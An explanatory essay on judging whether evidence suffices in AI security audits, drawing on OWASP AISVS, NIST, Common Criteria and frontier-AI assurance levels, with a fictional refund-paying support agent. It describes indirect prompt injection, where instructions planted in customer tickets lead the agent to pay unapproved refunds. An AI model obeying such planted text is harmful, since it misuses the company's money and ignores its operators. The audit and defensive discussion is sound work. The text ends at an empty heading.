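# Evidence sufficiency in AI security audits

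## What does an AI security audit verify?

An AI security audit examines whether the safeguards around an AI system are in place and work. The auditor starts with a written list of statements that should be true of the system, then gathers evidence and records a conclusion on each. Organisations ask for audits when a customer, a regulator or a board wants more than the developer's word before an AI product handles personal data or money. Published standards now specify much of what an auditor examines, but they give far less guidance on when the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion. Two auditors with the same list can disagree on whether the evidence for any item is sufficient.

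### From control to verdict

A *control* is a technical or organisational safeguard meant to prevent, detect or limit a security failure. For example, if a company lets an AI system pay refunds but holds any refund above £100 until an employee approves it, the approval step is a control. A *requirement* is a written statement, in a standard or a policy, of what a control must do, such as make high-impact actions wait for human approval. Requirements are general because they have to fit many systems, so the auditor turns each one into a *claim*, a precise statement about the system being audited, such as "the refund tool pays nothing above £100 unless a named employee has approved that payment". *Evidence* is anything the auditor collects that helps show whether the claim is true, including design documents, settings, logs, interviews and live tests. A *finding* is the auditor's recorded conclusion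 on the requirement, together with the evidence for it.

A single security requirement can contain several claims that need to be checked separately. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, give assessors a method for checking how organisations outside the US government protect sensitive government data. They split one requirement about privileged accounts (those with an administrator's powers) into separate statements: that the organisation has defined who may hold such accounts, that it restricts the accounts to those people, and that the holders must use an ordinary account for ordinary work. An organisation can define who may hold the accounts but fail to restrict them to those people, and a single yes or no for the whole requirement would hide that. Ross and Pillitteri use the term *assurance case* for a body of evidence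 organised into an argument that some claim about a system is true.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is *supported* when the evidence shows, to the standard the audit calls for, that it holds, and *refuted* when the evidence shows that it does not. It is *undetermined* when the evidence shows neither. Ross and Pillitteri use only two outcomes, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", and the second also covers cases where the assessor could not get enough information. A reader who sees only that label cannot tell whether the company has to repair a broken control or look for better evidence because a log file is missing.

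### How an audit differs from a test or a certificate

Penetration testers attack a system and report the weaknesses they managed to exploit. HackerOne, which sells such testing, describes its product in *From Guardrails to Proof* as evidence that someone can exploit a weakness, as opposed to a warning that someone might. A successful attack is very strong evidence against a security claim. If a tester extracts an unapproved £500 refund, the claim about the refund tool is false, whatever the company's written policy. But a failed attack shows only that certain attempts did not work in the time available. Attacks also leave many requirements untested, such as whether someone reviews the system's logs each month.

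In a red-team exercise, people play an adversary with a goal, then report how far they got and what the defenders should learn from it. Hacken's *AI Red Team Handbook*, another vendor's document, lists aims that include practical exploitation of weaknesses, feedback to developers, and a better understanding of threats specific to language models within the organisation. Penetration testers also exploit weaknesses, and in AI work the terms "red teaming" and "penetration testing" overlap a good deal. Neither exercise obliges anyone to reach a verdict on each item in a list of requirements.

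Management-system certification is less direct evidence that an AI system's controls work. A certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, concludes that the organisation has the policies, roles and review routines that the standard calls for. A certified company can still run an agent with a broken refund limit. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, likewise writes that governance documents alone do not prove that AI controls work. He is a consultant at LRQA, which sells testing services, but the argument does not depend on his authority, because a tool can skip an approval that policy requires.

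Self-assessment tools can look like audits because they also produce scores and reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus*, users of the free tool RAID-AI rate their own controls from zero to five, without connecting the tool to their systems or uploading documents. The tool does not independently verify anything, so the scores are based on what a team believes about itself. An auditor may use such a score, a certificate or a penetration tester's report as evidence, but produces a verdict on each requirement and gives reasons for it.

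### The OWASP standard for AI

One recent source of requirements that an audit can check is the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a not-for-profit body known for its free guidance on software security. OWASP describes AISVS as a community-driven catalogue of testable security requirements, and modelled it on its older Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) for web applications. *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026), by the consultancy Blueinfy, explains that architects, developers and reviewers check a product against ASVS while they design and build it, rather than waiting for a penetration test to find vulnerabilities. OWASP intends AISVS for the same use, as well as for audits and for comparing suppliers.

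Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Some chapters cover how a system is built and run: training data, the model's lifecycle, infrastructure, the supply chain, and monitoring and logging. Others cover model inputs and outputs, access rights, memory and searchable document stores, and resistance to deliberate attack. Two chapters cover agents, the AI systems that act through software tools. OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels, which rise with the system's risk.

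OWASP explains its numbering by quoting one requirement, C9.4.3 from the chapter on agents, which reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." These credentials are the keys or tokens with which an agent proves its identity to other software. Rotating them means replacing them, so that a stolen key soon stops working. An auditor must verify both that the company has defined a schedule and that it has replaced the credentials on schedule. The requirement does not specify an interval, so a company that rotated its keys once every ten years would meet it as written. It also does not specify how many past rotations an auditor should see before trusting that the next one will happen.

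According to OWASP's *序文*, the preface to a draft of the standard in a partly translated Japanese edition, every requirement opens with "Verify that" and can be objectively validated through testing, inspection or audit. This is only partly true of C9.4.3. Whether a key changed on 1 March is an objective matter, but deciding whether there is enough evidence of the change still requires judgement.

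OWASP's companion research wiki helps with that judgement, covering all 191 requirements across 60 pages. For each requirement, it lists the threats and past incidents that the control addresses, the audit steps, tools and evidence for verifying it, and caveats such as immature tooling or open research questions. But an auditor must still decide what to conclude when half of the evidence is missing or a year old.

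OWASP says that AISVS is not a governance framework, contains no method for assessing risk, and recommends no products. The draft preface adds that AISVS does not repeat the general application security covered by ASVS, such as the handling of login sessions, and that organisations should apply the two together. An AI product could therefore meet every AISVS requirement at its level and still handle login sessions insecurely.

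OWASP offers no official AISVS certification. OWASP's *Assessment and Certification*, a page from its separate standard for language models, states that OWASP does not certify vendors, verifiers or software, and advises caution about anyone's claim to such a certificate. OWASP's description of AISVS mentions no certification scheme. The reliability of a claim that a system "meets AISVS Level 2" therefore depends on the auditor's evidence.

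Some published descriptions of the standard do not match the 1.0 text. Sulin, Memisyazici and colleagues (2026), who lead the project, still described it as having more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters in the listing for a conference talk on 25 June 2026. An earlier OWASP project page, preserved in a copy of the repository, has a category for "Training Data Governance & Bias Management", where 1.0 has "Training Data Integrity & Traceability". A page that counts 13 categories or 14 chapters describes a draft. In late August 2026, OWASP listed 1.0 as the latest stable version, with 1.01 in progress.

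The numbering can also change between versions. OWASP locks the text of each release but allows later ones to add, remove or materially edit requirements, so it recommends citing the version with the number, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. An audit finding that cites only C9.4.3 may refer to different text two years later.

### An example: the support agent

OWASP describes an agent as an intelligent software system that perceives its environment, reasons about it, makes decisions and acts towards specific objectives autonomously. A simple example is a customer-support agent at a fictional online retailer of household appliances. All figures for this example are illustrative.

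Customers contact the agent about 30,000 times a month through a chat window on the company's website. They ask where an order is, how to descale a kettle, or whether they can get a refund. The agent looks up the relevant information, answers, and resolves simple cases itself. Support staff take over the conversations it hands off and approve larger refunds. A small engineering team maintains the agent's instructions and settings, and an editor in the support department maintains the documents.

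| Part | What it does | Nearest AISVS chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Writes the replies and chooses when to call a tool; the company rents it from an outside provider | Model lifecycle and change control; model behaviour |
| System prompt | Standing instructions from the company on tone, refund policy and what to keep private | Model behaviour |
| Document store | About 4,000 manuals, help articles, policies and past support tickets, which the agent searches for relevant passages | Memory, embeddings and vector databases |
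| Tools | Look up an order, change a delivery address, pay a refund, hand over to staff | Agentic security; Model Context Protocol |
| Approval queue | Holds refunds above £100 until an employee decides | Agentic security |
| Filters | Screen incoming messages and retrieved passages for hostile instructions, and replies for private data | Input validation; model behaviour |
| Logs | Record conversations, tool calls and approvals | Monitoring and logging |

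The tools connect to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes it as an open protocol, led by the AI company Anthropic, that gives language models one standard way to reach outside data and tools. AISVS devotes a chapter to the protocol. According to Beard, that chapter's requirements include checking permissions for each tool and screening tool responses for hidden instructions before they enter the model's context (the text the model works from).

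The document store includes past support tickets with text that customers wrote, so an outsider can add text to the store by filing a complaint.

The company chose Level 2 before the audit began. OWASP recommends that level for production systems, customer-facing AI and systems that process personal data. The support agent fits all three descriptions and also pays out money. It runs no critical infrastructure and nobody's physical safety depends on it, so the company saw no reason to choose Level 3.

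### Why AI systems strain ordinary audit practice

Much audit practice developed around software that behaves the same way each time. A payment program that rejects an unapproved transfer today will reject the same transfer tomorrow unless somebody changes the program, so an auditor can learn a good deal by reading the code and trying the transfer once. In the talk *OWASP AISVS*, Komenda (2026), one of the project's leaders, argues that traditional approaches to security often assume that systems are static and deterministic, while AI systems produce probabilistic outputs and make decisions on the fly. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text and, under the usual settings, picks one at random according to those probabilities. The support agent may therefore refuse a suspicious request on Monday and grant the identical request on Tuesday, even though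 nobody has changed the agent.

The code is also only part of what determines the agent's behaviour. Rewriting two sentences of the system prompt, or adding a document or a tool, can change how the agent handles refunds without altering a line of the program. Arcjet's *How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection*, a security vendor's account of its own product, explains why. An ordinary program treats a record it receives from another program as data, but when a tool returns the same record to an agent, the model may use a field in it to decide what to do next.

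Attackers exploit this through *prompt injection*, text written so that a model will treat it as an instruction. The injection is *indirect* when the text arrives in a document or a tool's response rather than in the user's own message. tairc's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* describes a system that refuses an obvious attempt to override its instructions, but then mistakes text in an ordinary-looking document for a trusted command and prepares an action its user never requested. The refusal showed that the model could recognise an obvious attack, but not whether it would treat untrusted content as an instruction. Similarly, an auditor who tests the support agent only through the chat window has evidence about how it handles attacks in user messages, but not about how it handles instructions planted in old support tickets.

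The company does not own the model, so the provider may retire a version or alter the service on its own timetable. Earlier test results then describe a system that no longer runs. Beard reports a warning from LRQA that annual or infrequent validation is under pressure because software and AI systems change continuously. As a testing firm, LRQA has an interest in more frequent testing, but a changed model is still a reason to doubt old results.

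Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes ETSI EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Like OWASP, the standard treats AI as a distinct category of technology for security purposes. The reasons include poisoned training data, indirect prompt injection and weaknesses that come from complex training and deployment. The standard combines measures against these with established security practice, which is sensible because much of any AI system is ordinary software.

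The extent of the difficulty depends on where a control sits. If the £100 limit is a line of code in the refund tool, the tool holds back a £500 payment whatever the model writes, and the auditor can read the line and try a few amounts on either side of the limit. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, it holds only when the model follows that sentence, and one successful test is weak evidence that it will hold for the next customer. In both cases the auditor has to record the *configuration under test*, meaning the exact model version, prompts, filters, tools, permissions and settings that a piece of evidence describes. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a test result from March applies to the agent customers are using in June.

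## What does the target level require of the evidence?

The retailer chose Level 2 for its support agent. That determines which AISVS requirements the auditor checks, but not how thoroughly. Two auditors could both write "meets Level 2" even if one accepted the engineering team's word that large refunds wait for approval, while the other read the refund tool's code and tried to get a large refund through without approval.

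Auditors use the word "level" in two senses. The *target verification level* is the level of a standard that the company wants its system to reach. The company chooses it based on risk before the audit begins. The *assurance level* is how much confidence the auditor can justify in a conclusion, given the access, time and methods available.

### Which controls must hold

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* defines its three levels by the controls each contains. Level 1 has baseline controls that every AI system should have. Level 2 has standard controls for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 has advanced controls for systems that must withstand sophisticated attacks. Level 1 applies to every system, so a Level 2 audit of the support agent covers all requirements marked 1 or 2.

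The level of a requirement does not determine how well an auditor checks it. For example, ASVS, the web standard that OWASP recommends alongside AISVS, has a Level 3 requirement on *formula injection* and a Level 1 requirement on login tokens (Yardeni, 2026, *What's New in ASVS v5*). Formula injection is possible because spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. A customer could hide a formula in a complaint, and it would run when a support manager opens an exported list of tickets. Login tokens are the strings of text that keep a customer signed in, and the server must reject a token once its expiry time has passed.

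Suppose the auditor checks the Level 3 requirement that the export neutralises formulas only by asking a developer, who says that it does. For the Level 1 requirement on login tokens, the same auditor reads the code that checks expiry, sends expired tokens to every address that accepts tokens, and searches three months of logs for an expired token that got through. A reader who sees only the level numbers would probably trust the formula result more, although the evidence for it is weaker.

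The confusion comes from ASVS itself. The project's home page, OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, describes an aim of making both the coverage and the rigour of verification more uniform. Earlier versions of the standard linked rigour to the level. OWASP's *ASVS process* calls Level 1 applications "completely penetration testable", meaning a tester could check them from outside. For Levels 2 and 3, OWASP's guidance for certifiers called for access to designers and developers, project documents, source code, and a test system with at least one account for each role.

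The link between Level 1 and outside testing never held for every requirement. Even the simplest application should keep sensitive data out of its logs, but an outside tester usually cannot read them. Yardeni, a member of the ASVS working group, reports that version 5 made the levels relative and risk-based instead of presenting them as minimum, standard and advanced baselines. The group also recognised that penetration tests should cover code. An auditor therefore cannot generally justify testing only from outside just because a requirement is Level 1.

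Some schemes deliberately separate the requirements an application must meet from the level of assurance that it meets them. *Improving your application security with the OWASP ASVS*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, describes the Cloud App Security Assessment, run by an industry alliance that Google helped to found. The alliance took its requirements from ASVS and offers several levels of assurance that an application meets them. For a low-risk application, a self-assessment or an automated scan is enough. Two companies can therefore claim to satisfy the same requirement with very different evidence.

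OWASP's wording for AISVS can add to the old confusion by making a level sound like a grade of confidence. OWASP describes a level as indicating "the depth of security assurance" and, in the draft preface, "the depth of assurance required". Beard uses similar language when he reserves Level 3 for cases where business impact, regulation or adversaries justify "deeper assurance".

But the level definitions in AISVS 1.0 describe only controls and the systems that need them. OWASP sets no sample size, number of tests, log period or degree of access for any of the three levels. The draft preface does not tie testing, inspection or audit to a particular level, and the research wiki offers suggestions about evidence only as context. An auditor who reports that the support agent "meets Level 2" has told the reader which controls hold, but not how certain that finding is.

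### Depth and coverage in the NIST scheme

Other bodies do grade how closely an assessor has looked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses two scales in *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022; patch release 5.1.1, November 2023), its catalogue of procedures for assessing security and privacy controls. *Depth* is how rigorously the assessor examines each item, interviews people about it or tests it. *Coverage* is how many items the assessor looks at, and which ones. According to The Art of Service's summary, *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 3.2.3.2*, the assessor applies each method at a basic, focused or comprehensive level and sizes the sample to fit the assurance needed.

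| Value | Depth | Coverage | What the assessor can hope to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | High-level reviews and general questions; tests that assume no knowledge of the system's internals | A representative sample of items | The control is in place and free of obvious errors |
| Focused | Closer study of particular areas; tests that use some knowledge of the internals | A representative sample, plus specific items that matter most to the assessment | As for basic, with increased grounds for confidence that the control is correct and works as intended |
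| Comprehensive | Detailed and thorough study; tests that use substantial knowledge of the internals | A sufficiently large sample, plus specific items that matter most | As for focused, with further grounds for confidence that the control works consistently over time |

An audit can score high on depth and low on coverage, or the reverse. An auditor who reads every line of the refund tool's code but ignores the support agent's other three tools has great depth and poor coverage. Exporting the permission settings of all four tools gives complete coverage but little depth, because a tool may not enforce its settings.

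Yardeni's slides give a good example of what extra depth can uncover. A service sends users one-time login codes, and a limiter is supposed to stop anyone after five wrong guesses. The original limiter let through 47 of 50 attempts. An automated detector also reported eight places where parts of the program could interfere with one another by using the same data at the same time. After a repair to the shared data, the detector found nothing and the test passed.

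A tester with no view of the code might have stopped there. But the repaired program still read the number of failures, checked it against the limit and stored the new number as separate steps. Two guesses that arrived together could both read "four" and both go ahead. Under ASVS requirement 15.4.2, the check and the action that depends on it must happen as a single step. A reviewer who looks for this in the code can find the gap, even though the automated check and the test both passed.

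The NIST values still leave the auditor with a lot to decide. "Representative" and "sufficiently large" are not numbers, so two assessors can both claim focused coverage with samples of quite different sizes. ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, which reprints NIST's announcement of the revision, says the organisation should use its risk assessments to decide how extensive, rigorous and intense the work must be. Pillitteri likewise says an organisation can tailor the procedures to its stated risk tolerance. This flexibility is reasonable for a catalogue meant to fit many systems, but an auditor who writes "focused" in a report should add what was in the sample and how many items it had.

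### Common Criteria and the strength of the attacker

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, clearly separate the requirements for a product's security functions from the requirements for its evaluation. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* notes that organisations use them for formal product certification. Packages of the evaluation requirements form seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Moving a product from EAL2 to EAL4 requires the developer to supply more evidence and the evaluator to do more with it, but adds no security functions to the product.

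At EAL1 the evaluator works mainly from the user guidance and a description of the product's functions, and tests a selection of those functions. From EAL2 the developer also provides design information and the results of its own tests. At EAL4 the developer also makes source code available. At EAL5 the developer writes the design in a partly formal notation, and at EAL7 it must support central parts of the design with mathematical proof. Higher levels cost more and take longer, so developers of ordinary commercial products seldom seek the highest ones.

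The evaluator also searches for exploitable weaknesses at every level. From EAL1 to EAL3, the product must resist attackers with basic attack potential, in Common Criteria terms. The standard rises to enhanced-basic at EAL4, moderate at EAL5, and high at EAL6 and EAL7. Evaluators work out attack potential from the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attack would require.

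Attacker strength therefore affects the two kinds of level differently. OWASP reserves Level 3 for systems that face sophisticated attacks, and the company responds by adding controls. Under the Common Criteria, the evaluator tries harder to break the existing controls when the assumed attacker is stronger. The support agent's auditor also has to consider attacker strength, although Level 2 of AISVS gives no guidance on it. A bored customer might paste a well-known hostile instruction into the chat window. A fraud ring might spend six weeks filing complaints worded so that the agent later retrieves them and pays refunds. If the auditor tries only attacks copied from public lists, the results support a claim about the bored customer but provide almost no evidence about the fraud ring. So the auditor should state the assumed attacker in the claim.

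A Common Criteria certificate applies to the evaluated version of a product in a specified configuration. This suits a smart card better than it suits the support agent, because the agent's model provider can change the service from one month to the next.

### AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor is in an audit's conclusions. The audits cover the products and the security and safety practices of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors in other industries already make a similar distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance.

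The assurance level describes how confident an auditor is in the audit's conclusions, not how good the company's safeguards are. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
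| Access | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; limited internal information; written statements from the company | Partial view of system internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; records of decisions and incidents; staff across several functions | Full view of all models and training data; relevant internal communications; authority to examine any system or decision | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; model weights and deployment settings; short-notice visits to facilities |
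| Methods | Private test suites; limited red-teaming; document review; a few interviews | Repeating a sample of the company's own tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware verification; unannounced inspections; several independent teams; attacks on the verification system itself |
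| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; material misstatements | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion; tampered hardware supply | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
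| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Achievable, with early pilots done | Early to mid-2026, given investment | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with significant investment | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost figures. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in demand for such assessments. Brundage and colleagues placed some very recent assessments at AAL-1 and recommended that level as the floor for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, but the methods may still not be ready. A reader offered an "AAL-2 audit" should ask whether the auditor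 had the access and did the work listed in that column.

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor still uses company documents to save time, but draws conclusions mainly from evidence they gather directly. Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions for both levels. The AAL-1 auditor reports having found no evidence, in three weeks of outside queries, that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The AAL-2 auditor reports having reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

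One weakness of the scale is that it combines several things in a single number. From AAL-1 to AAL-4, the auditor gets more time and deeper access, examines more of the company, and relies less on its honesty. These often go together for a frontier developer, but they need not for a narrow claim. If the £100 refund limit is a line of code, an auditor can check it in the live version and be very sure of the result within a day. AAL-1 would understate that confidence, even though the engagement was short and covered one system.

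The prices would also be far too high for a household-appliance retailer. But its auditor can adopt the practice of listing, next to each degree of confidence, what could still be wrong. If the company supplies a file of the agent's settings, the auditor should record whether anyone checked that the file came from the live agent. Comparing the file with the live agent's settings would take the retailer perhaps an hour. Without that check, the conclusion depends on the company having exported the right file, and treating a test copy as the real system is one of the errors of scope that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

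### Writing down what would be enough

The support agent's auditor can now separate the decisions, starting with the requirement level, which the company has already set at Level 2. If the company thinks a requirement does not apply to its system, the auditor records the reason then, before anyone knows whether the company would have met the requirement.

Next the auditor decides how much confidence each claim needs. Brundage and colleagues make this choice depend partly on what the audit costs and how much harm an error would do. The same reasoning applies within a single audit, because some errors would hurt the retailer far more than others. An instruction planted in an old support ticket could make the agent repeatedly pay £90 refunds that never reach the approval queue before anyone noticed. The claim that the agent resists such instructions therefore deserves more work than one about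 the wording of a monthly report. The requirement's own level is a poor guide to how much work a claim deserves, since a Level 1 control may be the only one protecting the company's money from an attacker.

Last, the auditor decides what evidence would suffice and records this in a plan before testing. For each claim, the plan lists the results that would support it and those that would refute it. Any other result leaves the claim undetermined. The table gives three entries from such a plan, and all the figures are illustrative.

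| Claim | Confidence needed | Enough to support | Enough to refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund tool pays nothing above £100 unless a named employee has approved that payment | Focused depth, with every route to a payment covered | The live code applies the limit on every route; a test refund of £100 goes through, and refunds of £100.01 and £500 wait; each larger refund in the past three months matches a named approval | One larger refund paid without approval |
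| An instruction planted in a support ticket does not lead the agent to pay a refund | Focused depth, against an attacker who can file tickets for several weeks | 300 planted instructions, written by the auditor, lead to no refund in a copy with the live settings | One refund traced to a planted instruction |
| The company replaces each of the agent's keys every 90 days | Basic depth, with every key covered | The key store's log shows each key replaced on time over the past year | One key left in use for longer than 90 days |

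The auditor has to justify choosing 300 by how often the company can tolerate a failure. Another auditor might want 1,000. They can debate the number while the plan is still a draft, before either of them knows the results.

Suppose the company deletes refund logs after six weeks, so the auditor can't get the three months of logs the plan requires. Every larger refund in those six weeks has an approval, the code applies the limit, and the test payments behave as they should. Under the plan, the claim stays undetermined, although nobody has found anything wrong. Without a written criterion, an auditor would be tempted to call this evidence enough, particularly with a fee outstanding and a customer waiting for the report. The auditor may later decide that the claim needed less than three months of logs, but has to argue for that openly, knowing it can look like lowering the standard to fit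 the evidence.

Setting the criterion early also gives a company time to preserve its records. A company that learns in January that the auditor will want three months of logs can stop deleting them. If it doesn't find out until the auditor arrives in March, it may have already deleted them permanently.

One objection is that a company that knows what evidence will satisfy the auditor can produce that evidence instead of improving the control. The danger is greatest for controls that depend on a model or a filter, because an engineer can make a filter block 300 known attack texts without making it any better at catching new ones. To address this problem, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures rather than validate ones the company preselected. They also want test environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the tests, and point to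 comparable arrangements in food safety, medical devices and car emissions.

The best reply is to disclose the criterion and keep the test material private. The retailer can know that the auditor will plant 300 instructions and tolerate no resulting refunds, without seeing the instructions. The approval claim requires less secrecy. If the engineering team prepares for the audit by enforcing the £100 limit on every route to a payment, disclosing the criterion has improved the system. Faking the approvals would require an employee to commit fraud by falsifying past records. An auditor who suspects this needs independent copies of the records, whatever the plan contains.

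The reply works less well in a small company, where the engineers who run the test copy can usually read its logs. The auditor's texts are then no longer secret after the first run. A retest after repairs needs new texts, because reusing the original 300 would mostly show whether the engineers remembered them.

A fixed plan could also keep an auditor from following up a surprise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but remain free to change their methods and scope as issues emerge. The auditor can add a test or tighten a criterion at any time, recording the date and the reason. Loosening a criterion after seeing the results should be harder, and the report should give the verdict under both the original and the loosened criterion. Suppose the auditor of the support agent discovers halfway through that staff can also issue refunds from an old administration page,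 which the engineering team had forgotten to mention. The plan has no test for that page, so the auditor adds one, records the date and the reason, and holds the page to the same £100 limit as the refund tool.

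## What makes evidence sufficient?

The support agent's auditor chose in advance what evidence would be enough for each claim, and must be able to defend that choice. Financial auditors face the same problem when they judge a company's accounts from limited records. Their standards distinguish the quantity of evidence from its quality.

### Quantity and quality

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. *AS 1105*, its current standard on evidence, defines *sufficiency* as the measure of the quantity of evidence and *appropriateness* as the measure of its quality. Evidence must be relevant and reliable to be appropriate. Auditors need more evidence for riskier controls.

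Evidence is relevant when it bears on what the auditor wants to establish. If the retailer's engineers rewrote the refund tool in May, approval records from February are weak evidence about the new tool, however carefully the company kept them. A monthly total of refunds is not detailed enough to show whether anyone approved a particular £500 payment.

Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. An auditor therefore gets stronger evidence by opening the approval queue than by relying on a screenshot of it that an engineer emails. Company records are more reliable when the company controls them well, so an auditor who uses the refund logs also needs to know who can edit them.

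Better evidence reduces the need for more evidence, but the PCAOB says that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Suppose ten engineers tell the auditor that large refunds wait for approval, but they all learned this from the same induction guide. They would give the same answer even if the tool had stopped holding large refunds for approval last week. The PCAOB does not let auditors base a conclusion about a control's effectiveness only on what company staff tell them.

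ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, also distinguishes between the quantity and quality of evidence, although its wording may soon change. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from the IAASB, which issues the standard, includes a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. The board is taking comments until 15 December 2026.

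Auditors of US government programmes follow the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) Yellow Book, most recently revised as *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). GAO's *Requirements*, a Yellow Book text on evidence, adds *validity*, the extent to which evidence represents what it is supposed to represent. For example, a settings file from a test copy is not valid evidence of the live settings. Under GAO's test, evidence is sufficient if it would persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. In the retailer's case, such a person would know that a company can have several ways to issue a refund, and would ask whether the auditor had tried them all.

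### Which gaps matter

Few companies can produce a complete set of records, and some gaps are harmless. *Materiality* is the threshold above which a gap or an error matters. *Conducting Audits* (2025), part of the information security manual from New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), counts distorted, missing or incorrect information as material when it is likely to affect the system's risk and security. If the evidence is materially deficient, the auditor may have to run more substantive tests, or suspend the audit until the audited agency corrects the deficiencies.

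Suppose the retailer's log lists 240 refunds above £100. In six entries the approver's name is misspelt but the staff number is correct, which makes no difference to the conclusion. Another entry, for £104, has no approval. This is material to the security auditor, though a financial auditor would probably ignore £104, because it may reveal a way around the approval step that somebody could use again for larger sums. The security auditor has to find out whether nobody approved the refund or the approval just wasn't recorded.

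GCSB also advises auditors of larger systems to check how the agency treats its major risks, sample the rest, and weigh the cost of extra evidence against its benefit. Cost can be a good reason to stop collecting evidence, but it does not strengthen the evidence already collected, so a claim that would cost too much to test stays undetermined.

GCSB contradicts PCAOB and GAO by calling sufficiency a measure of the quality of evidence, "not the quantity". An auditor who took that literally could accept one excellent approval record as proof that employees had approved all 240 refunds. The support agent's auditor needs evidence that is both appropriate and sufficient. Evidence is appropriate if it is relevant to the claim and comes from a reliable source, and sufficient if there is enough of it to support the claim at the level sought.

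### The argument between evidence and claim

Auditing standards describe good evidence but leave much of the reasoning from that evidence to a conclusion up to professional judgement. An assurance case puts that reasoning in writing. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The UK Ministry of Defence, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Because the argument is specific to an application and environment, one that covers refunds through the chat window may not hold for refunds through the old administration page.

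*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation whose main components are claims, arguments and evidence. For the retailer's claim about refunds above £100, the evidence might be that the auditor requested £500 without approval and the tool rejected the request. The argument connecting this evidence to the claim relies on further statements, which the paper calls side-claims. One is that the tool under test runs the same code as the live tool, and another is that the £500 request reached the approval check. Writing these down helps a reviewer see where the reasoning could fail.

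A *defeater* is a doubt or objection that could make the argument fail. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types:

| Type of defeater | What it challenges | Example for the refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | The payment log contains a £240 refund that nobody approved |
| Undermining | The quality of the evidence | The settings file came from a test copy |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The tool refused the £500 because the test customer had never spent that much, so the request never reached the approval check |

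An undercutting defeater can be hard to notice because the evidence may be accurate. In the example, the auditor did ask for £500 and the tool did refuse it. The auditor can answer the doubt by repeating the test with a customer whose order was worth £500.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, requires a deliberate search for defeaters to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the developer to join the search. Financial auditors have a related duty. The PCAOB counts information that contradicts management as audit evidence and requires auditors to resolve inconsistencies between sources.

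The search has no obvious end, so a reader needs to know which doubts the auditor considered. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers and finds that engineers often document defeaters poorly. It proposes a standard card that records who raised a doubt, what prompted it, where it applies, how the team answered it and what risk remains. It also recommends keeping rejected challenges, which would save the retailer's next auditor from investigating the test customer's spending history again. Gohar and colleagues have tried the card on only two case studies, so its benefits in real audits are still uncertain.

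### Working back from the claim

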